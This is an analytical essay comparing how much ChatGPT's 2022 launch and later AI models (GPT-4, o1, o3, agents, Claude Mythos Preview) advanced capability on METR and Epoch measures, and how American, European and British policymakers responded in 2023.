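# ChatGPT, later capability gains and what drives AI policy responses

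## What is being compared, and why does it matter for forecasts?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, an AI company, released it to the public for free on 30 November 2022. Over the following year, the US Senate held hearings on AI, President Biden signed an executive order about it, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. But software developers had been using language models from the same family as ChatGPT's for months before its release. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and its rivals released far more capable systems, including models that solve hard mathematics problems and agents that operate a computer on their own. Governments seem to have responded much less to those releases.

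This is less surprising if societies react to what people happen to notice about a technology than if they react in proportion to what it can do. A first look at the record doesn't settle which explanation is right, because in 2026 governments reacted quickly to a model that the public could not use.

### What OpenAI released in November 2022

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This gives it most of its knowledge and skill, but it needs a second round of training to become good at answering people. OpenAI (2022) described this second round for ChatGPT in its launch post. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a separate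 program that scores a reply by how well people would probably like it. An algorithm then adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored higher, and OpenAI ran that process several times. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022. It had already used almost the same method on InstructGPT, a sibling model for following written instructions, released in January 2022.

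Very little of ChatGPT's underlying ability was new, according to the people who built it. Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed four of them for MIT Technology Review. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said that the models did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year through the API, the interface that lets other programs call a model. The interviewees had some reason to play down the release, since they were also explaining why they had thought their existing safety standards were good enough for it. But a later technical finding supports the same conclusion. OpenAI reported in *GPT-4*, the post announcing its next model, that human feedback does not improve exam performance and, without deliberate effort, lowers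 it.

ChatGPT changed how people could use the model. It had a free web page with a text box, and it kept track of the conversation, so a user who got a poor answer could ask again. Schulman said that it also understood more readily what people wanted. Leike called this "amazing progress", which I think should temper the claim that nothing happened technically. Someone who could never get a useful answer from the older models could now get one, so the ability available to ordinary people rose a lot even though the ability that benchmarks measure hardly changed.

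OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT. The company called the release a "research preview", and VentureBeat's launch-day story, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, called it an "early demo". OpenAI staff bet on how many people would try the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) reproduces. OpenAI counted a million users within five days.

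Two months later Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported an estimate of 100 million monthly users for January. The estimate is plausible, but ChatGPT's growth is unlikely to have been a record. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, traced the record claim to a bank analyst who had said only that he could not remember an app scaling so fast. Pokémon GO, a mobile game from 2016, reached 100 million downloads in 27 days, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users. Downloads are not quite the same as users, and the game had months of advance publicity, whereas Korzekwa found no news articles mentioning ChatGPT before its launch.

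In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that moves an issue up the policy agenda. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to ChatGPT, which seems right, but also describes the launch as "carefully staged". That is hard to reconcile with the betting pool, or with The Atlantic's report that some of OpenAI's own safety staff did not realise the launch had happened. OpenAI deliberately released ChatGPT as a free web page, but it was users who made the launch a spectacle.

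### The releases

The comparison runs over these models and products:

- 30 November 2022: ChatGPT. It could answer questions, draft text and help to correct code, and it sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible. Anyone could use it free.
- 14 March 2023: GPT-4. It handled longer and more intricate instructions and did well on professional exams, including a simulated bar exam. That result was perhaps the most widely publicised of its abilities, according to *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*. ChatGPT's paying subscribers got access, and developers joined a waitlist.
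- 12 September 2024: o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning a language model that learns to work through long intermediate steps before it answers. It was better at hard problems in science, coding and mathematics. Paying users could send it 30 messages a week at first. The comparison with PhD students that OpenAI (2024) made in the announcement concerned an update still in development.
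- 20 December 2024 (announced) and 16 April 2025 (released): o3, a stronger reasoning model. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, covered the announcement for Fortune. The version that OpenAI eventually released could also search the web, run code and work with images while it reasoned, as OpenAI (2025) explained, and it went to paid plans.
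- 23 January 2025: Operator, an agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps with tools and little supervision. It filled in forms and ordered groceries through its own web browser. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) limited it to American subscribers on the Pro plan, which cost $200 a month, as Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, noted.
- 17 July 2025: ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor. It worked on a virtual computer of its own, where it could run code, do research and produce spreadsheets and slides. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) again offered it on paid plans only.
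- 7 April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It could find and exploit unknown flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people, and had found some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) confined it to eleven partner organisations and some 40 others that maintain critical software.

ARC Prize, which runs a test of grid puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard, tested OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024 and reported a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). OpenAI later confirmed that the model it released in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested. Anyone looking for a public reaction to that jump therefore has to decide whether to count from December, when experts saw the result, or from April, when customers got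 a different version.

Access also narrows as the models on the list become more capable, from everyone, to subscribers, to a few dozen chosen organisations. There are exceptions (free users could try o4-mini, a smaller relative of o3, from the day o3 came out), but the pattern is strong enough to make the effects of capability and access hard to separate. If more capable models drew less reaction, that might be because capability matters little to governments, or because hardly anyone outside the industry had used the models.

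### Terms

Five terms recur in the argument, and a town with a dangerous road junction will do as an example for all of them.

A *response function* is a rule in a forecast or model that says how much regulation or caution follows from a given input. For a town, the rule might be one new speed hump for every three crashes. Another forecaster might base the rule on complaints instead of crashes, and would predict a different number of humps.

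*Salience* is how much attention an issue gets at a given time. The junction has public salience in the week when every parent at the school gate is talking about it. Public salience need not rise together with elite salience, since the road engineer may have been worrying about the junction for years.

*Novelty* is how far an event departs from what its audience had seen or expected. The first crash on a street everyone thought was safe is more novel than the tenth crash at a corner known for crashes, even if the tenth does more damage.

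*Attention measures* count things such as hearings, speeches, news stories, searches and bills introduced. In the town example, the measure is the number of letters to the local paper. For ChatGPT, Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets from the nine weeks after launch. That is a lot of attention, but tweet counts don't measure whether any law was passed.

*Binding output* means enacted laws, regulations and enforceable orders. In the town, this is the new speed limit, with fines. The council's debate about the junction and a haulage firm's promise to drive more slowly do not count.

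Capability is different from all of these. In the town, it would be something like the speed of the traffic, which can increase for years before anyone remarks on it. AI models can also improve without people noticing, and the companies have been fairly open about this. OpenAI conceded that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "can be subtle" in casual conversation. When it released o1-preview, it told customers that an older model would serve them better for many common purposes. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed out that every task in OpenAI's demonstration of Operator was already easy to do without AI.

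### Why forecasters need an answer

Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe has to assume something about how others will respond as AI improves. Suppose two forecasters agree about the technology and expect AI systems to become much more dangerous over the next five years. One assumes that governments and companies will add safeguards as the systems improve, and that these will offset much of the new danger. The other assumes that they will act only when the public is alarmed, and that the public will get used to each model within a few months. The second forecaster should be considerably more worried, solely because of a different assumption about how safeguards follow capabilities, which is called the response function. There is little evidence for choosing between response functions. Some of the only direct evidence comes from the few capability jumps since ChatGPT and what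 governments did after each. These cases are not independent, since a government that passed rules after one model may see less need for them after the next.

OpenAI's staff made a small forecast of this kind and got it wrong. Greg Brockman, another cofounder, wrote a year after ChatGPT's launch that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, Business Insider reported. They knew the models well, but the excitement came earlier, with ChatGPT, which launched on a less capable model. It is less clear whether they were also wrong about governments, because most of the policymaking of 2023 came after GPT-4 as well.

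### Three claims to test

The puzzle depends on three claims, and each could fail separately.

1. The year 2023 saw the biggest surge in AI policymaking. This may hold for some measures and not for others. A hearing takes weeks to arrange and a statute can take years, so attention could peak in one year and binding output in another.
2. ChatGPT caused the surge. GPT-4 followed it by only 104 days, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate, and the European Union had been working on its AI Act since before either existed. The claim needs evidence that officials did things because of ChatGPT that they would not otherwise have done, or would have done later.
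3. Later gains in capability produced nothing comparable. The reasoning models and agents of 2024 and 2025 are the main evidence for this claim, and the response to Claude Mythos Preview is the main evidence against it. If that response was as large as it looks, a forecast that runs on public salience alone has trouble explaining why governments moved so fast over a model that almost nobody had tried.

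## How large were the capability gains at each step?

Ordinary benchmarks are little help in comparing a model from 2022 with one from 2026, because good models already answer nearly all the questions correctly. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, reports that GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-4 scored 86%, so no later model could match that 42-point gain. Harder tests are little help in comparing older models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, solved 65% of a demanding set of programming problems and a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8%, but older models would all score close to zero.

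Two measures cover the whole period. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### The time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR relates an AI agent's success on a task to the time people need for it. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a collection of mostly programming tasks as fast as they can. The average of the successful times is the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.

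The curve is a logistic one, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's time horizon, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever β is, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Take a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1. It succeeds on two thirds of half-hour tasks and one third of two-hour tasks.

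A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

METR's time-horizon estimates are weakest for the longest tasks, because METR has few of them and has timed people on even fewer. In early 2026 it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this left Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval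 of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI's use in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to draw conclusions about jobs from a horizon, though it matters less for comparing models.

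### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, writes the relation out as

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is the logistic curve again and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose α is 1. A model that scores 88% is then two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. Epoch runs this backwards. It takes the scores of a couple of hundred models on dozens of benchmarks and finds the capabilities and difficulties that fit them best. GPT-3.5 and o3 need never have taken the same test, as long as models in between link the tests that each of them took.

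The scale's units are arbitrary, chosen by Epoch AI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5's score is about 15% higher, but that doesn't mean the model is 15% better. Epoch does hold that equal differences in score represent equal gains, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

Lewis disputes this. The equal gaps come from the choice of a logistic curve, and other curves can fit the same scores about as well but give different gaps. Researchers also design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the tests change as the models do. Lewis accepts that these problems leave the order of the models mostly unchanged. I find the objection convincing for small differences in gap size, but less convincing for very large ones.

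### The releases on both measures

All the horizons in the table except the last come from METR's original set of estimates. The ECI scores come from a version of Epoch AI's table that includes GPT-3.5. Each gain is relative to the row above. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview only on the revised tasks, so its gains are relative to METR's revised figure for GPT-5, 214 minutes.

| Model | Time horizon | Gain in doublings | Gain in minutes | ECI | Gain in ECI points |
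|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 9 seconds | | | no score | |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 36 seconds | 2.0 | 0.5 | 118.6 | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.2 | 4.8 | 125.8 | 7.2 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 39 minutes | 2.9 | 34 | 142.3 | 16.5 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 minutes | 1.3 | 55 | 146.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 0.6 | 44 | 150.0 | 3.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | over 16 hours | at least 2.2 | at least 746 | no score | |

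The o1 in the table is the full version, released three months after o1-preview. The table omits Operator and ChatGPT agent because neither Epoch's tables nor METR's list of updates includes them.

ChatGPT has no row because it launched on a GPT-3.5 model and added little or nothing on either measure. The big gain of 2022 came with GPT-3.5, which Epoch dates to March. It scored 14 points higher than InstructGPT, from January, which scored 104.6. That gain is about twice the later one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Scores that old are very uncertain, and Epoch's interval for InstructGPT runs from 80 to 112. But if the estimate is roughly right, one of the largest gains in the series happened when only developers could use the models.

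METR continued the series after Mythos Preview, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks later in 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were still growing fast but getting harder to measure. Some kept improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on the ECI, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

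### Which jump was the largest?

Measured in doublings, GPT-4 was the largest step in the table. The increase from 36 seconds to 5.4 minutes is ninefold, or slightly more than three doublings. The increase from GPT-4 to o1 is sevenfold, or nearly three doublings, so it was about the same size but took much longer.

Measured in human work time, GPT-4 added less than five minutes, o1 added more than half an hour, and Mythos Preview added at least 12 hours. On the ECI, o1's gain was more than twice GPT-4's, a much smaller difference than in work time.

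Measuring capability in minutes can overstate a gain, even though minutes seem the natural unit because an employer cares how much work a model can take over. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Anthropic raised this to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 two and a half months later. Lewis points out that if capability rises in proportion to minutes, this step was a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI before it, but hardly anyone who used both models would say so.

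Gains measured in doublings are also more reliable than gains measured in minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, using more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which would change the minutes gained at each step by the same factor. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

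Even so, doublings may not all represent equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and compares that with how long they take people. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 falls between two and 30 minutes, so the step was probably smaller than its 2.9 doublings suggest. On the ECI, however, it is the largest step in the table. The two measures cover different tests, so both results could be correct, in which case there is no single answer to how large the step was.

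The comparison also depends on which edition of the data one uses. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4's horizon 25-fold, whereas GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3's 36-fold, which makes the earlier generation's leap the larger one. METR's revision then cut its estimate for GPT-4 to 3.5 minutes and raised the one for GPT-5 to 214. On those figures GPT-5's improvement is 61-fold. METR did not retest GPT-3, but dividing 3.5 minutes by the old figure of nine seconds gives an improvement of only 23-fold for GPT-4. The order of the two leaps reverses because METR changed some of its tasks and its testing software, with no change in the models at all. (Mixing old and new estimates is a rough method, though METR does the same when it draws its long-run trend.)

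Whether the later jumps were "larger" therefore depends on the scale, and a forecaster can easily pick one that suits a conclusion. The comparison with ChatGPT is safer. On every one of these scales, the gain at its launch is close to zero and the gains from later models are well above zero, so the later models were larger technical steps that drew smaller reactions.

GPT-4 is the difficult case because its significance depends on how capability gains are counted. Most of the policymaking of 2023 came after it, and a forecaster who counts in doublings can argue that governments were responding to one of the biggest capability jumps on record. In that case, measured capability explains the 2023 response fairly well, but not the quiet after o1. A forecaster who counts in minutes has to find another explanation for both the 2023 response and the quiet after o1.

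### Faster progress in smaller steps

Epoch AI found that progress sped up after GPT-4, when reasoning models arrived. The best score on the ECI rose by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year with earlier models. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the speedup is equivalent to the horizon doubling about every four months instead of every ten.

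It is unclear how general the speed-up is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found it in the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests, but not in a fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts allowed. The first three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can therefore train a model by letting it try repeatedly and rewarding success. Lewis suspects that the change in benchmarks produced some of the apparent speed-up. An earlier Epoch analysis also dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which slightly weakens the case that reasoning models caused it. I would treat the acceleration as real for programming and mathematics and as an open question elsewhere.

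Fast progress can still come in small steps if companies release models often enough. GPT-4 held the top score on the ECI for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. No later model has held it for nearly as long, and o1 held it for just over three months. The top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with each staying there for a median of about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress adds about 2 points, compared with the 7 points by which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5.

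The gains over the best model already on sale are therefore more modest than those in the table, which mostly compare OpenAI's models with one another. In Epoch's September 2026 figures, o1-mini, released the same day as o1-preview, beat the previous best model by 6.6 points. The full o1 then added 6.0, and o3 added 2.4. Greenblatt (2025) similarly noted in August 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, that the horizon METR measures had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, but without any very large jumps.

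The early gains looked even faster to people whose first language model was ChatGPT. Those who paid for GPT-4 on the day it came out saw the horizon double about three times in 104 days, or once every five weeks. Developers who had used GPT-3.5 since March 2022 saw the same gain over a year. From GPT-4 to o1, slightly less than three doublings took 21 months, even for customers who bought every OpenAI model. These later gains were spread over several releases, which is one reason they were easier to miss.

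GPT-4 had the highest ECI score of any public model from March 2023 until February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored less than one point higher, well within the margin of error. The best public model therefore hardly improved on the ECI for nearly a year, and governments did most of their 2023 work on AI during that time.

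## What did governments do in the year after ChatGPT, and what caused it?

Most of what American and European governments did about AI in 2023 was not legally binding. They held hearings, collected promises from companies and signed a declaration. Italy took the first enforceable action, which had more to do with privacy than with the model's capabilities.

### The main acts, in order

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT while it investigated. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, trace the order to months of media coverage and a recent breach involving users' data and chat queries. The Garante found that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training models on that data.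 It also found that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI blocked Italian users.

The block lasted about four weeks. In *ChatGPT*, a notice of 12 April, the regulator, Garante privacy, asked for a clear privacy notice, an age check at sign-up, a way for people to have false statements about them corrected or erased, and a publicity campaign on radio, television and the web. None of these conditions limited what the model could do. Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* that the service returned on 28 April.

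The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. That was the only fine over generative AI under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court annulled the fine in March 2026 on a question of jurisdiction, without examining the alleged violations.

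On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about rules for AI. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Several senators from both parties supported a federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury. By late July the Senate Judiciary Committee had held five hearings on AI that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). In September Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, announced a framework for legislation, which had no legal force. Blumenthal called it "a blueprint" in a statement published by his office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

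On 14 June the European Parliament voted to add rules for foundation models to the EU's draft AI Act. The Parliament's text defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to many tasks. *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024) describes the proposed duties: developers would have to assess and reduce risks, check their data for bias, give technical documents to the companies that built on their models, and disclose when AI had generated something. The vote settled only the Parliament's position for negotiations with the member states, and France, Germany and Italy then resisted regulating the models themselves.

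The December 2023 deal kept some of these rules. It gave developers of general-purpose models transparency and copyright duties, with an exemption for open-source models. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations would also have to assess risks, carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The Act became law in 2024, so the Parliament's proposal did eventually lead to binding rules, but not in the year after ChatGPT.

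On 21 July, the White House announced commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies agreed, among other things, to let outside experts test their models before release and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Crowell & Moring noted that the commitments were voluntary.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October, had more force. It told federal agencies to write standards for safe AI and to protect workers and consumers. It also required companies to report safety tests to the government for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No known model had reached that level, so at first the order's main safety rule applied only to future models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

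Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Britain opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. Britain also proposed an international scientific report on AI safety at the summit, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body that would test advanced models but had no power to make a company hand one over.

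### What ChatGPT started and what it changed

Coming after ChatGPT is weak evidence of coming because of it. The table sorts the acts by what documents and officials' own statements support.

| Act | Date | Whom it bound at the time | Relation to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's draft AI Act | April 2021 | Nobody | Already under way |
| EU Council's text on general-purpose AI | 6 December 2022 | Nobody | Already under way |
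| Italy's order | 30 March 2023 | OpenAI | Begun because of it |
| US Senate hearing | 16 May 2023 | Nobody | Begun because of it |
| European Parliament's foundation-model rules | 14 June 2023 | Nobody | Redirected by it |
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | Nobody | Probably begun because of it, but aimed at models beyond GPT-4 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Federal agencies, and developers of future large models | Probably redirected by it |
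| Bletchley summit and safety institutes | November 2023 | Nobody | Redirected British policy, after GPT-4 and expert warnings |

The European Commission published a policy paper on AI in 2020 and the draft law on 21 April 2021 (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch. That text concluded months of negotiation, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). ChatGPT therefore cannot have caused the text's new section on AI systems that people can use for many different purposes, which Digital Policy Alert describes in *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*.

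Wolff and colleagues think ChatGPT was largely why the Parliament added definitions of both "foundation models" and "general purpose AI systems". Part of their case is weakened because the Council was already working on general-purpose AI, although it left much of the detail to later rules. The Parliament's distinctive contribution was a set of duties that would apply to foundation models themselves, however they were used.

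There is good evidence that ChatGPT prompted those duties. The 2021 draft required little more than transparency from chatbots. Early in 2023, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members steering the Act through the Parliament, told Reuters that he did not expect the text to cover generative AI in depth. But in February he and his colleague Brando Benifei reportedly proposed listing "generative AI systems such as ChatGPT" as high-risk. The Parliament dropped that listing and wrote the separate duties instead. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told Tech Monitor in the spring that legislators had begun a "race to regulate something" they weren't ready for.

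The Italian Garante's reasons for its order directly concerned ChatGPT and its users, so there would have been no order without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's role in the Senate hearing is almost as clear. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Hawley said the senators could not have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". But he was making an opening speech, not describing how the subcommittee chose its topics, and he overstated the point. Senator Ted Cruz said he had chaired a congressional hearing on AI in 2016.

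But Congress had shown little interest in the years between. Gulf News reported in June 2023 that when Jerry McNerney took over the House of Representatives' AI caucus in 2018, a typical meeting drew about 18 or 20 of the 435 members. Tudorache contacted the caucus in 2020 and found little political momentum. He visited Washington in May 2023, attended a briefing with Altman, and found "a different mood". Altman also hosted a private dinner where he showed members of Congress how ChatGPT could write a speech for them. Lawmakers could try this technology themselves, which may have changed the mood as much as any report about it.

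Blumenthal gave another reason for acting early. Congress had faced the same choice with social media, he said, and "failed to seize that moment". A chatbot launched in 2010, before legislators had that regret, might have met a slower response. This makes it harder to use 2023 to predict how governments will treat the next technology, because some of the response came from how they had treated social media.

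The executive order also grew out of earlier work. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, the White House published a set of principles for automated systems, mostly about discrimination, privacy and people's right to an explanation. Biden's staff would probably have kept working on those problems without ChatGPT, but the reporting rule for very large models addressed a different concern.

### How a sense of crisis changed British policy

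Britain would soon host a summit on the dangers of AI, but in March 2023 its government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who had recently visited London, told Tech Monitor that British officials had a clear plan but "just don't actually want to regulate very much". He wasn't sure that generative AI had really come up during his trip, though ChatGPT had been out for more than three months by then.

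In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) examines why this changed, using a branch of policy analysis that studies ideas, particularly how officials' description of a problem shapes what they do about it. She finds that the release of well-known generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 set off widespread concern about "existential threats", meaning threats to humanity's survival. British policymakers came to see a crisis and to regard AI as a threat to an interest that all of humanity shares, and they changed their approach in response. Cheung concludes that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a form of power in its own right.

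Her account, unlike a simple response function, explains why Italy, Britain and the United States saw different problems in ChatGPT even though they all got it at the same time. Italy's regulator treated it as a breach of privacy law, Blumenthal compared it with social media, and the British government came to treat the models behind it as a possible danger to humanity. The three countries also had different institutions and laws, so framing can't be the whole explanation. But a forecaster who knew only how much attention ChatGPT would attract could not have predicted which problem each government would see.

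The study cannot establish what Britain would have done without the sense of crisis. The government also had an interest in leading the world on something. In June 2023 two former party leaders, Blair and Hague (2023), called for a national laboratory on safe AI in *A New National Purpose*, whose full title promised Britain a "World-Leading Future". Britain's institutions and diplomacy also changed more than its law, since the government still did not propose a general AI act.

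Experts told politicians about the models, so officials could react to a model's abilities without having measured them or even used the model. On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two of its signatories, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, appeared before Blumenthal's subcommittee in July with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*). New Statesman (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in 2023 about whether AI threatened humanity's existence. A commentator on the legal blog Inforrm thought such claims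 had "jolted" Sunak into action. Russell had been warning about advanced AI for years, but it took ChatGPT to get most politicians to listen.

Cheung (2024) argued in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* that warnings of extinction grabbed headlines while more mundane harms deserved attention, such as those to journalism and to the shared knowledge people find online. If she is right, the sense of crisis may have drawn attention to AI but away from some of its harms.

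### The survey of local officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) has evidence from before and after ChatGPT's release on whether officials changed their minds or a few prominent ones got more airtime. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys American officials, drew random samples of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, and asked the same questions both times.

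The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, whose support could rise less because it started higher. The overall increase of 18 points is about six times the standard error for samples of this size, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The two waves surveyed different people, so they don't measure how many individuals changed their minds.

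Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in officials' answers about any of the particular risks surveyed, including surveillance, job losses and war between great powers, or in their support for any specific policy. But officials became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected it to be positive and 55% expected it to be negative.

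More officials wanted regulation, then, without a clear rise in any particular fear. This is roughly what we would expect if ChatGPT had made AI feel important and out of control without teaching people much about what it would do. But the survey's design may hide some of the change. Everyone answered the question on regulation, while each official saw only some of the questions on risks and five of the 15 on policies, so a real shift on a specific question would have been harder to detect. The main analysis also counted "don't know" as a neutral answer. When Hatz and colleagues instead estimated what those officials would have said, they found that between the waves, expected benefits fell significantly and expected harms beyond the officials' own communities rose significantly.

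The survey cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4, because both came out between the two waves, as did the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and chatbots from Microsoft and Google. An extra wave in February 2023 would have helped, since any rise by then could not have come from GPT-4. Local officials' views are also only indirect evidence about the decisions of 2023, as most of them thought it unlikely that their own government would have to make any decision about AI in the next few years.

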